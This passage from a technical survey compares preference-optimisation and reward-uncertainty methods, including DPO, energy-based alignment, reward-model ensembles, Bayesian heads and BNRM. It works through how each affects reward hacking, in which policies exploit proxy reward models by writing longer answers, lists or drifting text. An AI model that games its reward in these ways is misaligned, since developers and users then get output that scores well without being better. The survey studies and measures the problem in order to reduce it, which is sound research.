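Rafailov and colleagues used the formula for $\pi^*$ in 2023 to remove the separate reward model from the pipeline. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), solves the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, the term cancels. DPO then replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and fits that model directly to the comparisons:

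$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big), \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The quantity $r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta=0.1$, their implicit rewards then differ by $0.1\times 2\log 2\approx 0.14$, which corresponds to a 53% chance that people prefer the first.

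DPO replaces reward modelling and reinforcement learning with one supervised training run on stored comparisons. It needs only the model being trained and a frozen copy of the starting model, and neither has to generate text during training. In PPO, however, the policy generates its own responses during training, so a drift towards strange text raises the KL penalty. DPO's loss for each comparison uses only the probabilities of the two stored responses, so it may not penalise such a drift.

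### Many solutions for the same comparisons

DPO reaches $\pi^*$ only if the implicit reward equals the true reward plus a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. In *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that minimising the DPO loss does not guarantee this, because the loss can have many minimisers and only one meets the condition.

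Take a prompt with four possible responses. People compare A with B and prefer A 75% of the time, and they compare C with D and prefer C 75% of the time. Nobody compares a response from one pair with a response from the other. The best fit has a reward gap of $\log 3\approx 1.10$ within each pair. Raising the rewards of A and B by the same amount leaves that gap alone, and so leaves the loss alone. If the starting model gives all four responses equally often and $\beta=1$, the resulting policies are:

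| Added to the rewards of A and B | Average loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.2 | 0.56 | 67.5% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| $-2.2$ | 0.56 | 7.5% | 2.5% | 67.5% | 22.5% |

In the second row, the policy produces B, which lost its comparisons, three times as often as C, which won. Asking people to compare a response from one pair with a response from the other would help distinguish the rows. If they split evenly between B and D, for example, only the first row fits the data. Asking more people about the same two pairs would not distinguish them.

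Preference datasets often have just one pair per prompt, so almost every possible response is left out of the comparisons. Hong and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry fit cannot be unique if even one response never appears in the data, and they point out that infinite data of that kind doesn't fix this. Suppose response A is preferred to response B, and each starts with a probability of 1%. Training could move them to 3% and 1%, or to 0.03% and 0.01% with the rest going to responses nobody has rated. The loss is the same in both cases, but in the second the preferred response has become about thirty times rarer. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. They link it to the common observation that training with such methods lowers the probability even of the example responses, and the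 model drifts into unexpected output that resembles reward hacking, even though there is no reward model.

Hong and colleagues also looked for the problem in a trained model. They compared rejected but relevant answers with responses written for other prompts, which should have a far lower true reward. After DPO training, the implicit rewards of the mismatched responses were not substantially lower.

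The practical importance of this is less clear than the algebra suggests. A neural network generalises across similar responses, so it can't shift the rewards of each pair freely. Sun and colleagues derived a convergence rate for Bradley-Terry reward models built on embeddings, which gives some theoretical support for relying on this generalisation. They also argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. The right order is enough for best-of-$n$ selection, but $\pi^*$ also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, and the comparisons in the example don't even fix the order of B and C.

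The starting point of training also helps. If each of the four responses had its own parameter, gradient descent from the starting model would end at the first row, because every step would raise one member of a pair exactly as much as it lowered the other. A large network shares parameters across responses, so its updates need not balance this way. The first row is also only a sensible default, and it is wrong if A and B are much better than C and D.

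Hong and colleagues consider the Bradley-Terry model adequate for training ordinary reward models but flawed when applied to DPO's implicit reward. The example doesn't support such a sharp distinction, since a separate reward model can also shift its scores for A and B together. The stronger reason to treat DPO differently is that reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the policy and penalizing it for its distance from the starting model.

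### Energy Preference Alignment

Hong and colleagues' alternative is to model a choice among all possible responses instead of a choice between two. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that people prefer $y$ to every other response. They assume

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y'))},$$

so the energy is minus the true reward. They fit a distribution $q_\theta$ of the same form, with the implicit reward $r_\theta$ in place of the true one.

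The minimizer is unique because the average of $-\log q_\theta$ over responses drawn from $p$ is smallest only when $q_\theta=p$. Taking logarithms of $q_\theta=p$ gives $r_\theta = r_{\mathrm{true}} + C(x)$, which is the condition that DPO needed. The constant $C(x)$ is fixed because the probabilities of $\pi_\theta$ must add up to one. To keep the partition function finite, Hong and colleagues assume that people could prefer only a finite set of responses, however large, and that the reward of everything else tends to minus infinity.

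Nobody can sum over all texts, so in practice they minimise a contrastive loss called Energy Preference Alignment (EPA):

$$L_{\mathrm{EPA}} = -\log\frac{\exp(r_\theta(x,y^+))}{\exp(r_\theta(x,y^+)) + \sum_{k}\exp(r_\theta(x,y^-_k)) + \sum_{j}\exp(r_\theta(x,\tilde y_j))}.$$

The $y^-_k$ are strong negatives, which are rejected responses to the same prompt. The $\tilde y_j$ are weak negatives, which are responses to other prompts in the dataset, so they require no extra data collection. With one strong negative and no weak ones, the loss equals the DPO loss.

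For example, suppose the implicit rewards are 0.2 for the preferred response, $-0.1$ for the rejected one and 0 for a mismatched one. Their shares of the denominator are 0.39, 0.29 and 0.32. The gradient raises the preferred response's implicit reward with a weight of 0.61 and lowers the other two with weights of 0.29 and 0.32. DPO's loss would not include the mismatched response, even though its implicit reward is higher than the rejected one's.

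The uniqueness theorem applies to the ideal fit, which requires winners drawn from $p$. Pairwise data doesn't provide these, because the winner of a comparison has beaten only one rival. Hong and colleagues argue that the winner is also better than infinitely many arbitrary strings of text, so it approximates a draw from $p$ closely enough. That seems reasonable for separating answers from gibberish, but not for comparing good answers with each other. In the four-response example, mismatched responses would become very improbable and stop contributing to the loss, and A and B could then move up or down together again.

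Fitting the full distribution to the winners in the pairwise data would give a unique answer, but not necessarily the right one. Suppose A beats B and C beats D 75% of the time, but the dataset compares A with B twice as often as C with D. A would then account for half of all wins and C for a quarter, so A's fitted reward would be 0.69 higher than C's only because its comparison came up more often. The energy function makes the solution unique by adding an assumption about where the winners come from, and researchers still have to check that assumption against how the data was collected.

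### Results against DPO

Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated four responses to each prompt. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's, with and without a correction for length. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10.

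| Training data | Method | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 8.16% | 5.47% | 6.44 |
| Pairs | DPO | 17.43% | 15.24% | 7.55 |
| Pairs | EPA, two weak negatives | 19.20% | 19.26% | 7.71 |
| Four responses per prompt | DPO extended to rankings | 15.95% | 14.68% | 7.57 |
| Four responses per prompt | EPA, two weak negatives | 22.03% | 21.44% | 7.58 |

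EPA leads in every comparison, but its length-corrected lead on pairs is a modest 1.8 percentage points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 20% has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. EPA's raw lead on pairs is clearer, at 4.0 points. The length correction raises DPO's score by about 2 points and leaves EPA's almost unchanged, which suggests that part of the raw lead comes from longer answers.

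EPA's advantage also shrinks against stronger versions of DPO. Adding a fixed margin to the loss brought the length-corrected scores to 22.33% for DPO and 23.00% for EPA. Weighting the examples by how likely the current policy is to generate them gave 21.90% for DPO and 22.80% for EPA.

Adding weak negatives did not consistently improve results, although in theory more negatives should bring the loss closer to the ideal fit. On pairs, the length-corrected win rate was 21.14% with one weak negative, 19.20% with two and 16.63% with six, the last of which is below DPO. With three strong negatives, adding up to eight weak ones raised the win rate to 24.54%, but the MT-Bench score then fell to 7.19. Weak negatives without any strong ones barely improved on the starting model. These mismatched responses seem mainly to limit drift, and Hong and colleagues describe them as a form of regularisation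 on DPO.

Their training curves fit this reading and bear more directly on reward hacking. DPO's MT-Bench score began to fall quickly after the first pass through the data, while EPA's peaked at the end of the second and then fell more slowly. When they varied $\beta$, GPT-4 scored EPA higher than DPO at large KL divergences from the starting model, and the two were indistinguishable at small ones. These scores came from only 80 prompts. GPT-4 had also labelled the training data, so the test shows resistance to overfitting GPT-4's preferences, but not necessarily people's.

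EPA leaves the rest of a DPO pipeline unchanged. It needs more computation because the model must also compute the probability of each weak negative, a mismatched response, given its new prompt. With two weak negatives, each example has four responses instead of two, which roughly doubles the computation. Hong and colleagues call the method's computation and memory requirements a major handicap.

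### Drawing samples from the energy model

An earlier method, Alignment with Residual Energy-Based Model (ARM), made the energy-based model an explicit target. Pang, Xiong and Zhou (2024) kept a reward model and trained the policy to imitate $\pi^*$. Standard RLHF minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which requires samples from the policy during training. ARM instead minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which requires samples from $\pi^*$. Given these samples, training becomes supervised, and Pang and colleagues could use DPO for that step.

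Sampling from $\pi^*$ then becomes the difficult part. A simple approach is to draw many responses from the starting model and pick among them with weights proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. This needs roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ draws, or about 400 per prompt when $\pi^*$ has a KL divergence of 6 from the starting model. ARM therefore replaces unstable reinforcement learning with simple but extensive sampling. Every error in the reward model also carries over, since an inflated reward makes a bad response more probable under $\pi^*$.

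*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* moves the reweighting to inference time. The unaligned large model proposes text, and a separate module estimates the weights for choosing among the proposals. The large model doesn't need retraining, but users may wait longer for the first word. Resampling token by token is meant to reduce this delay.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, use sampling to choose which rejected responses to train on. They start from the negative log-likelihood of an energy-based model over responses, $-r_\theta(x,y^+) + \log Z_\theta(x)$, and estimate the partition function $Z_\theta(x)$ from the preferred response and a few others. With only one other response, this estimate turns the negative log-likelihood into the DPO loss. The DPO loss can therefore be interpreted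 either as coming from a Bradley-Terry model of a comparison, which needs no partition function, or as coming from a model of all responses, with the rejected response as the sample for a very crude estimate of the partition function.

The second reading gives a reason to choose some rejected responses over others. The gradient of $\log Z_\theta$ is an average over responses weighted by their probability under the energy model, so improbable responses contribute little to it. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, approximates such an average by taking a few random sampling steps from a real data point. Chen and colleagues' version, MC-PO, takes one step. It computes the implicit reward of each stored candidate under the current model and picks one with probability proportional to $\exp(r_\theta)$.

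Suppose three candidates have implicit rewards of 1, 0 and $-1$. MC-PO picks them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the preferred response has an implicit reward of 1.5, the update has a weight of 0.38 with the first candidate and 0.08 with the last. Training therefore concentrates on rejected responses that the model does not yet separate clearly from the preferred one.

They tested this on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt, and averaged the results over three training runs. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, MC-PO won 35.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, against 33.7% for DPO with randomly chosen rejected responses. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, MC-PO scored 63.8% and DPO 60.3%. With a Mistral model, the AlpacaEval gap was larger, 30.9% against 25.1%, but DPO's standard deviation between runs was 6.8 points. MC-PO's was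 0.9, and this consistency may be more useful than the higher win rate. When the candidate responses all came from one well-trained Llama model, MC-PO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard shrank to 0.8 points, and another method, CPO, did better than both.

Giving DPO every rejected response made training four times as long and yielded only 34.2% and 59.6% with the Llama model, so more data alone does not explain the gain. MC-PO adds about 30% to DPO's training time and needs several candidate responses per prompt. In an online version, the current model writes new candidates between three rounds of training. This raised the Llama model's AlpacaEval score to 39.7% but required extra work to generate and rank the candidates.

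Hard negatives are risky when preferences are noisy. A rejected response that the model scores almost as high as the preferred one may really be almost as good, and people would then disagree about which is better. Without reliable rankings, a developer could train hardest on the least trustworthy labels. Chen and colleagues removed the second-ranked response from each Nectar prompt to reduce this noise.

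### A distribution over answers is not uncertainty about a reward

None of these methods estimates the uncertainty in one response's reward, because each response's energy is a single number. The distribution $\pi^*$ can be wide even when every reward is certain. For example, a request for a cat's name has thousands of good answers, and a reward model could correctly score them all equally. The distribution can also be narrow when the rewards are doubtful, if one answer has a high score based on very little data.

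Hong and colleagues' $p(y\mid x)$ comes closer to describing people, since it gives the share of choices each response would win. But it is an aggregate, so, like a Bradley-Terry reward gap, it can't show whether people are undecided or firmly disagree with each other.

Their uniqueness argument is related to model ignorance, but it aims for a single policy rather than a representation of uncertainty. The three policies in the four-response table fit the comparisons equally well and differ only in how they place A and B relative to C and D, which the comparisons don't determine. A model that represents uncertainty should therefore give A's lead over C a very wide spread until somebody compares responses across the two pairs. EPA and MC-PO each return one policy, and neither reports how many others the comparisons would have allowed.

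## The case for ensembles, Bayesian heads and other reward distributions

A direct way to find out which rewards the preference comparisons leave uncertain is to train the reward model several times and see where the scores differ. Such a set of models, called an ensemble, is the most common way to estimate reward uncertainty. Other researchers keep a single model and change its last layer to output a spread along with the score. Both methods have a clear advantage over EBRM because they learn from the comparisons themselves. EBRM learns from the base model's scores, which no longer show how often people disagreed or how much data each score was based on.

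### Ensembles and three ways to combine their scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data. The models differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and in the order of the training examples. Policy optimisation needs a single number, so Coste and colleagues tried three rules for combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$:

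$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

(Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, later derived all three from one formula.) The rules can disagree about which response is better, as in this invented example:

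| Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4, $-1$ | 3 | $-1$ | 1 |
| 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |

The mean ranks the first response higher, while the other two rules rank the second higher. The variance rule would also rank the first higher if $\lambda$ were below about 0.28. The two cautious rules help if the outlying model is accurate, but if that model is wrong, the worst-case rule rejects a good response.

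The spread of an ensemble measures uncertainty about the reward that shrinks with more data, even when raters disagree. If raters split 60/40 between two responses, all five models would, given enough data, learn the same reward gap of 0.41.

Coste and colleagues repeated the proxy-and-gold experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models, mainly proxies of 44 million parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. They flipped 25% of the labels in half of the experiments to imitate disagreement between annotators. The ensembles' final gold scores in best-of-$n$ selection, with up to 12,500 responses, were about 30% higher than the average single model's with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. The gold score never began to fall under the two cautious rules, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy.

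PPO was a harder test, because without a KL penalty the cautious rules reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

The ensemble's variance during these runs helps explain the result. When the policy trained on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times, so the policy was moving towards responses on which the members disagreed. With the variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

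An ensemble requires training, storing and running several reward models. Coste and colleagues consider this a small amount of compute compared with pretraining one larger reward model, and they found a noticeable gain from three members to four but little from a fifth. Five members need little compute and memory if each has 44 million parameters, but much more if each has 8 billion.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation an ensemble needs by putting three linear output layers on one shared model of 1.3 billion parameters. With ordinary PPO, the gold score showed the familiar rise and fall over 15 epochs, and the three-headed model countered the fall. The paper justifies using three heads by claiming that Coste and colleagues found no gain from a fourth ensemble member, but they did not report that.

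A small ensemble also gives only a rough estimate of how much its members' scores vary. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%, even if the scores are normally distributed. A penalty based on this estimate will therefore penalize some responses just because the five scores differed by chance.

### Errors that every member shares

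In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the members of an ensemble differ enough. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each version five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering a user helpfully, and summarising news articles without adding false claims.

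On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on the first two tasks, when two models from different pretraining runs each chose one of the same 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time. Test accuracy is evidently a poor predictor of how reward models will behave once a policy selects for high scores.

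Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero, so one model may score two responses 1 and 0 while another scores them 6 and 5. Both models imply the same preference probability, yet the variance of their scores for each response is 6.25. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero. Any method that penalises disagreement between Bradley-Terry models needs a similar correction.

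Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. On Reddit summaries with the largest models, best-of-$n$ selection beat the starting model 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model, as judged by a larger reward model. The aggregation rule mattered little. The mean was usually at or near the top and the worst-case rule was generally inferior, whereas Coste and colleagues had found clear benefits from conservative rules.

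Reward hacking also persisted in some ensembles and was visible in the responses. Only about 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, and preferred answers were no more likely to be lists than rejected ones. After reinforcement learning, about half the answers were lists when the policy was trained against the ensemble, and the same was true for three of its five members individually. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

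A little algebra shows why averaging can't fix this. Suppose each member's score has an error with variance $s^2$, and any two members' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. Then

$$\text{error variance of the mean} = s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right), \qquad \text{expected variance between members} = s^2(1-\rho).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five members reduce the error variance to 60% of a single model's, and no number of members can reduce it below 50%. Penalizing disagreement doesn't help with the rest, because error shared by all members causes no disagreement. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for policies. As an ensemble grows, the policy approaches the best policy for the members' mean reward, and if the members share a bias, that policy has the bias too.

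Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for closely matched responses that resemble the training data, but underestimate it for responses far from that data. All the members are extrapolating on those distant responses, and may do so in the same way. Optimisation tends to push a policy towards such responses. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly represent distance from the preference data.

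The objection also bears on cheaper ensembles. Output layers on one shared model have even less room to differ than separately fine-tuned copies. (EBRM has the same weakness, since it uses the base model's embedding.)

### Means, variances and quantiles

Disagreement among people calls for a different design. A mean-variance head has two outputs for each response, a mean reward $r$ and a variance $s^2$. *RewardUQ* sets out the statistical model behind the Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) and a few similar methods. As in Thurstone's model, the reward of each response is a random draw from a normal distribution, but here the Bradley-Terry formula applies to the two draws:

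$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(r_1 - r_2 + \varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; s_1^2 + s_2^2).$$

When the mean rewards of two responses differ by 2, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one is 88% without noise and about 73% if both standard deviations are 2. Training can fit the mean and standard deviation to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, and outputting the standard deviation as well adds almost no compute.

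A gap of 1 with no noise also gives 73%, so one kind of comparison can't separate a large gap with a large variance from a small gap with no variance. To separate them, the model needs data on how similar responses fare against stronger and weaker ones, but most responses in preference data appear only once.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses a distribution of this kind to look for hidden context, which is information that affected the annotators' judgments but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the annotator was. A wide distribution can reveal that such context exists, and developers can then choose responses that avoid very low values for some people instead of responses with the best average. The paper doesn't establish the conditions under which the method estimates the distribution accurately.

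However, a learned variance does not reliably measure model ignorance. The same network outputs both the mean and the variance, so on unfamiliar text the variance can be just as wrong as the mean. Some developers therefore combine learned variances with ensembles, and *RewardUQ* lists URM as both a mean-variance model and an ensemble.

According to Hahami and colleagues, the Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM) also generalises the Bradley-Terry formula to distributions and penalises the policy for uncertainty. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge edited images, using a normally distributed reward to absorb inconsistent labels, but in use the model outputs an ordinary score without its uncertainty.

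Quantile regression avoids the assumption of a normal distribution. A quantile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies, and the network outputs several of them. In its basic form, the loss for quantile $\tau$ when the observed reward is $r$ and the prediction is $q$ is

$$L_\tau(r,q) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(r-q) & \text{if } r \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-r) & \text{if } r < q.\end{cases}$$

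For the 10% quantile, predicting 1 too high adds 0.9 to the loss, and predicting 1 too low adds 0.1. The average loss is therefore lowest when a tenth of rewards fall below the prediction. This form of the loss needs numerical ratings as targets, which comparisons don't provide.

Hahami and colleagues credit Dorka (2024) with applying quantile regression to reward models. The learned distribution can have several peaks, and training uses its lower quantiles to avoid risk. In the earlier example with three possible rewards, the 10% quantile is 0 for the probably middling Response A and $-1$ for the good-or-bad Response B, so a cautious policy would choose A. The medians, 0 for A and 1 for B, favour B. Predicting all the quantiles lets the developer choose which to use, and requires one model with a few more outputs.

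### Bayesian linear heads

The recommendation to represent distance from the data has a simple implementation. A Bayesian linear head treats the weights $\theta$ of the last layer as uncertain. Before training they have a normal distribution around zero, and the comparisons narrow it. The Laplace approximation replaces the exact result with a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights, whose width depends on how sharply the fit worsens in each direction. With $z$ for the embedding, *RewardUQ* gives the reward and its spread as

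$$r = \theta^\top z, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I.$$

The sum runs over the training comparisons, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the initial assumption. Each comparison adds information about the direction in which its two embeddings differ, so the spread is small for embeddings along directions that many comparisons cover and large along directions that few cover.

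Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, one for length and one for an unusual format. The data has 100 comparisons between responses that differ by 1 in length and a single comparison between responses that differ by 1 in format. With $\lambda = 1$, $H$ has 101 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The spread is 0.10 for the embedding (1, 0), 0.71 for (0, 1) and 2.12 for (0, 3). The uncertainty would therefore grow rapidly as a policy drifted towards the unusual format, even if every member of an ensemble scored that format highly.

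But the head would miss excessive length, the standard example of reward hacking. If the fitted weight on length is 0.5, a response ten times as long as usual, with the embedding (10, 0), has a reward of 5 and a spread of only 1. The data gave strong evidence that longer responses were better within the range they covered, and the linear model extends that trend indefinitely. The spread also depends on the response only through its embedding, so a strange response with an ordinary embedding will have an ordinary spread.

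The formula also gives the uncertainty of a comparison. The embeddings (0, 3) and (1, 3) each have a spread of 2.12, but their difference is (1, 0), with a spread of 0.10. It is therefore nearly certain which response is better, even though how good each one is remains uncertain. Separate error bars for the two responses would not show this.

The full Laplace formula weights each comparison by the slope of the logistic function at the predicted gap, and this slope is at most 1/4. *RewardUQ* omits these weights to keep the computation practical. Where data is plentiful, the resulting spread is at most half of what the full formula gives, so $u$ is more reliable for comparing responses than as a standard deviation.

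According to Hahami and colleagues, the method needs one pass through the model and one matrix-vector multiplication. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, that adds about 17 million multiplications to the billions in the language model. Like an ensemble, the head measures the model's uncertainty rather than how much people disagree.

### RewardUQ's comparison of four methods

Most papers in this field test one method in one setting. *RewardUQ*, from February 2026, trained four kinds of uncertain reward model under the same conditions:

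| Method | Source of the spread | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of small networks | 20 two-layer heads on one frozen language model | 32 billion |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small trainable additions to the model's layers (LoRA) | 4 billion |
| DPO with dropout | 20 runs of one DPO-trained model with different units switched off | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | The formula for $u$ | 32 billion |

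Some of the models came from the general-purpose Qwen 3 family. Others were Skywork reward models of up to 8 billion parameters, which their developers built from Qwen 3 and trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The smallest models had 0.6 billion parameters. The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested it on RewardBench.

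Each model supplied an interval around every reward, and the researchers called a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses did not overlap. Let $T$ and $F$ be the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ the numbers of confident ones among them. The ranking score is

$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{T + \alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F + \alpha T}.$$

The score depends only on how confidence is divided between right and wrong predictions when $\alpha = 0$, but also depends strongly on accuracy when $\alpha = 1$. The researchers chose $\alpha = 0.2$.

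This compromise can give a lower score to a model with more useful uncertainty estimates. For example, a model might be right on 80 of 100 comparisons, and confident on 40 of those and on 4 of the 20 it gets wrong. Its score is $40/84 - 4/36 = 0.37$. An ordinary scalar model with the same accuracy has intervals of zero width, so it is confident about everything and scores $80/84 - 20/36 = 0.40$. The first model's confidence is a much better guide to whether it is right, since 91% of its confident predictions are correct, against 80% for the scalar model. A high ranking score is therefore weak evidence that a model's uncertainty estimates are useful.

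The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on UltraFeedback. The starting model made a larger and more consistent difference than the choice of method. The Bayesian head and the ensemble both leave the language model frozen, and they did considerably better when it was already a reward model. With a general-purpose model, they did worse than the adapters and DPO with dropout, which adjust the language model itself.

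That result makes sense for the Bayesian head, because its spread is only as good as the embedding it uses. It also reflects a difference in data, since the Skywork models were trained on about a hundred times as many comparisons as there are in the largest of the three datasets. The researchers conclude that most earlier work would have benefited from a better starting model. They attribute the diminishing returns from larger models to overconfidence.

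The methods differed little in calibration. On the two models examined most closely, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the expected calibration errors were all below 0.1, which still allows predictions to be off by almost 10 percentage points on average. The probability bounds had errors below 0.01, but this measure only penalises bounds that are too narrow, so very wide bounds would also score well. The one clear failure was the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model, whose bound error rose sharply.

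The study includes no energy-based model or mean-variance head. It also ran no reinforcement learning, so that the uncertainty estimates could be judged separately from the complications of PPO and DPO. RewardBench's responses are fixed and were not optimised against these models, so the results don't show whether the best-ranked method would also detect a policy that had begun to exploit it.

### A sparse Bayesian reward model

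Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, changed what the reward is made of. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) computes

$$r(x,y) = \theta^\top \Phi, \qquad \theta \ge 0,\; \Phi \ge 0,$$

where $\theta$ holds the strengths of 1,024 factors in a particular response and $\Phi$ holds one weight per factor for the whole dataset. Both are random variables. The language model's output sets the distribution of $\theta$, which stands for the ambiguity of preferences about that response, while the distribution of $\Phi$ stands for the model's uncertainty about what matters in general.

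Training maximises the Bradley-Terry likelihood, with a small penalty for moving away from initial distributions that favour values near zero. The penalty should leave most factors inactive for a given response and give little weight to factors that don't help across the dataset. Duan and colleagues hope this removes superficial cues such as length. They report that $\Phi$ corrected a misleading signal from $\theta$ in 25.5% of the test examples.

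The extra cost is low. Training took 4.18 hours instead of 3.88 for a 2-billion-parameter model and 11.86 hours instead of 11.70 for one with 8 billion. On RewardBench, BNRM beat both a scalar model and the average of three reward models:

| Base model and number of comparisons | Scalar | Ensemble of three | BNRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
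| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 75.7% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 77.5% | 78.2% | 79.5% |

The direct evidence on reward hacking comes from best-of-$n$ selection with 1,000 prompts and up to 405 responses per prompt. With Gemma 2, the scalar model gave its chosen responses the highest scores of the reward models compared, but the gold model rated those responses lowest. As $n$ grew, the gold scores of the scalar model's choices fell behind, while those of BNRM's choices did not. On a test set in which the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for the scalar model and 0.123 for BNRM.

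These results are encouraging, but the gold model was trained on the same feedback dataset as the proxies. Any bias in that dataset could affect both, and the test would not detect it.

The PPO results are less convincing. Duan and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama models and tested them on eight benchmarks. The paper reports average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the starting models, but averaging the individual scores in the same table gives gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. Most of the first model's gain comes from a trivia test and a reading test. For the second model, four of the five other methods had a higher average than BNRM.

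Two human experts did prefer the first model's answers after PPO to its answers before. They compared 50 pairs, and the trained model won 51% and lost 31%. Because the only baseline was the same model before PPO, this result doesn't show that training with BNRM works better than training with a scalar reward model.

It is also unclear how much the Bayesian part contributes. Weakening the penalty tenfold left the RewardBench result practically unchanged, at 72.7%. In the Gemma experiments, BNRM's learning rate was five times the baselines', which could explain some of its lead. The best-of-$n$ test ranked responses by score without penalising uncertainty, so BNRM's benefit seems to come mainly from a score that depends less on superficial features.

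### The reply from the energy-based side

Besides Lochab and Zhang's objection to the cost of extra models and retraining, supporters of energy functions can point out that most single-model methods fix the shape of the distribution in advance. A normal distribution for Response B would have its peak near 0.19, close to the least plausible of the three rewards. The two objections apply to different methods:

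| Method | Shape of the reward distribution | Full models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of full models | Any, but only as many points as members | Usually three to five |
| Ensemble of heads | Any, but only as many points as heads | One |
| Mean-variance head | Normal | One |
| Quantile regression | Any, at the chosen quantiles | One |
| Bayesian linear head | Normal | One |
| BNRM | Set by its random factors | One |
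| EBRM | Any | One, plus a small network |

Neither objection applies to quantile regression, and they mostly don't apply to an ensemble of heads. The complaint about retraining is also weaker against a Bayesian linear head, because developers can fit one to the stored embeddings of a finished reward model, much as they would fit EBRM. Fitting the head requires knowing which response won each comparison, but EBRM's filtering step uses that information too.

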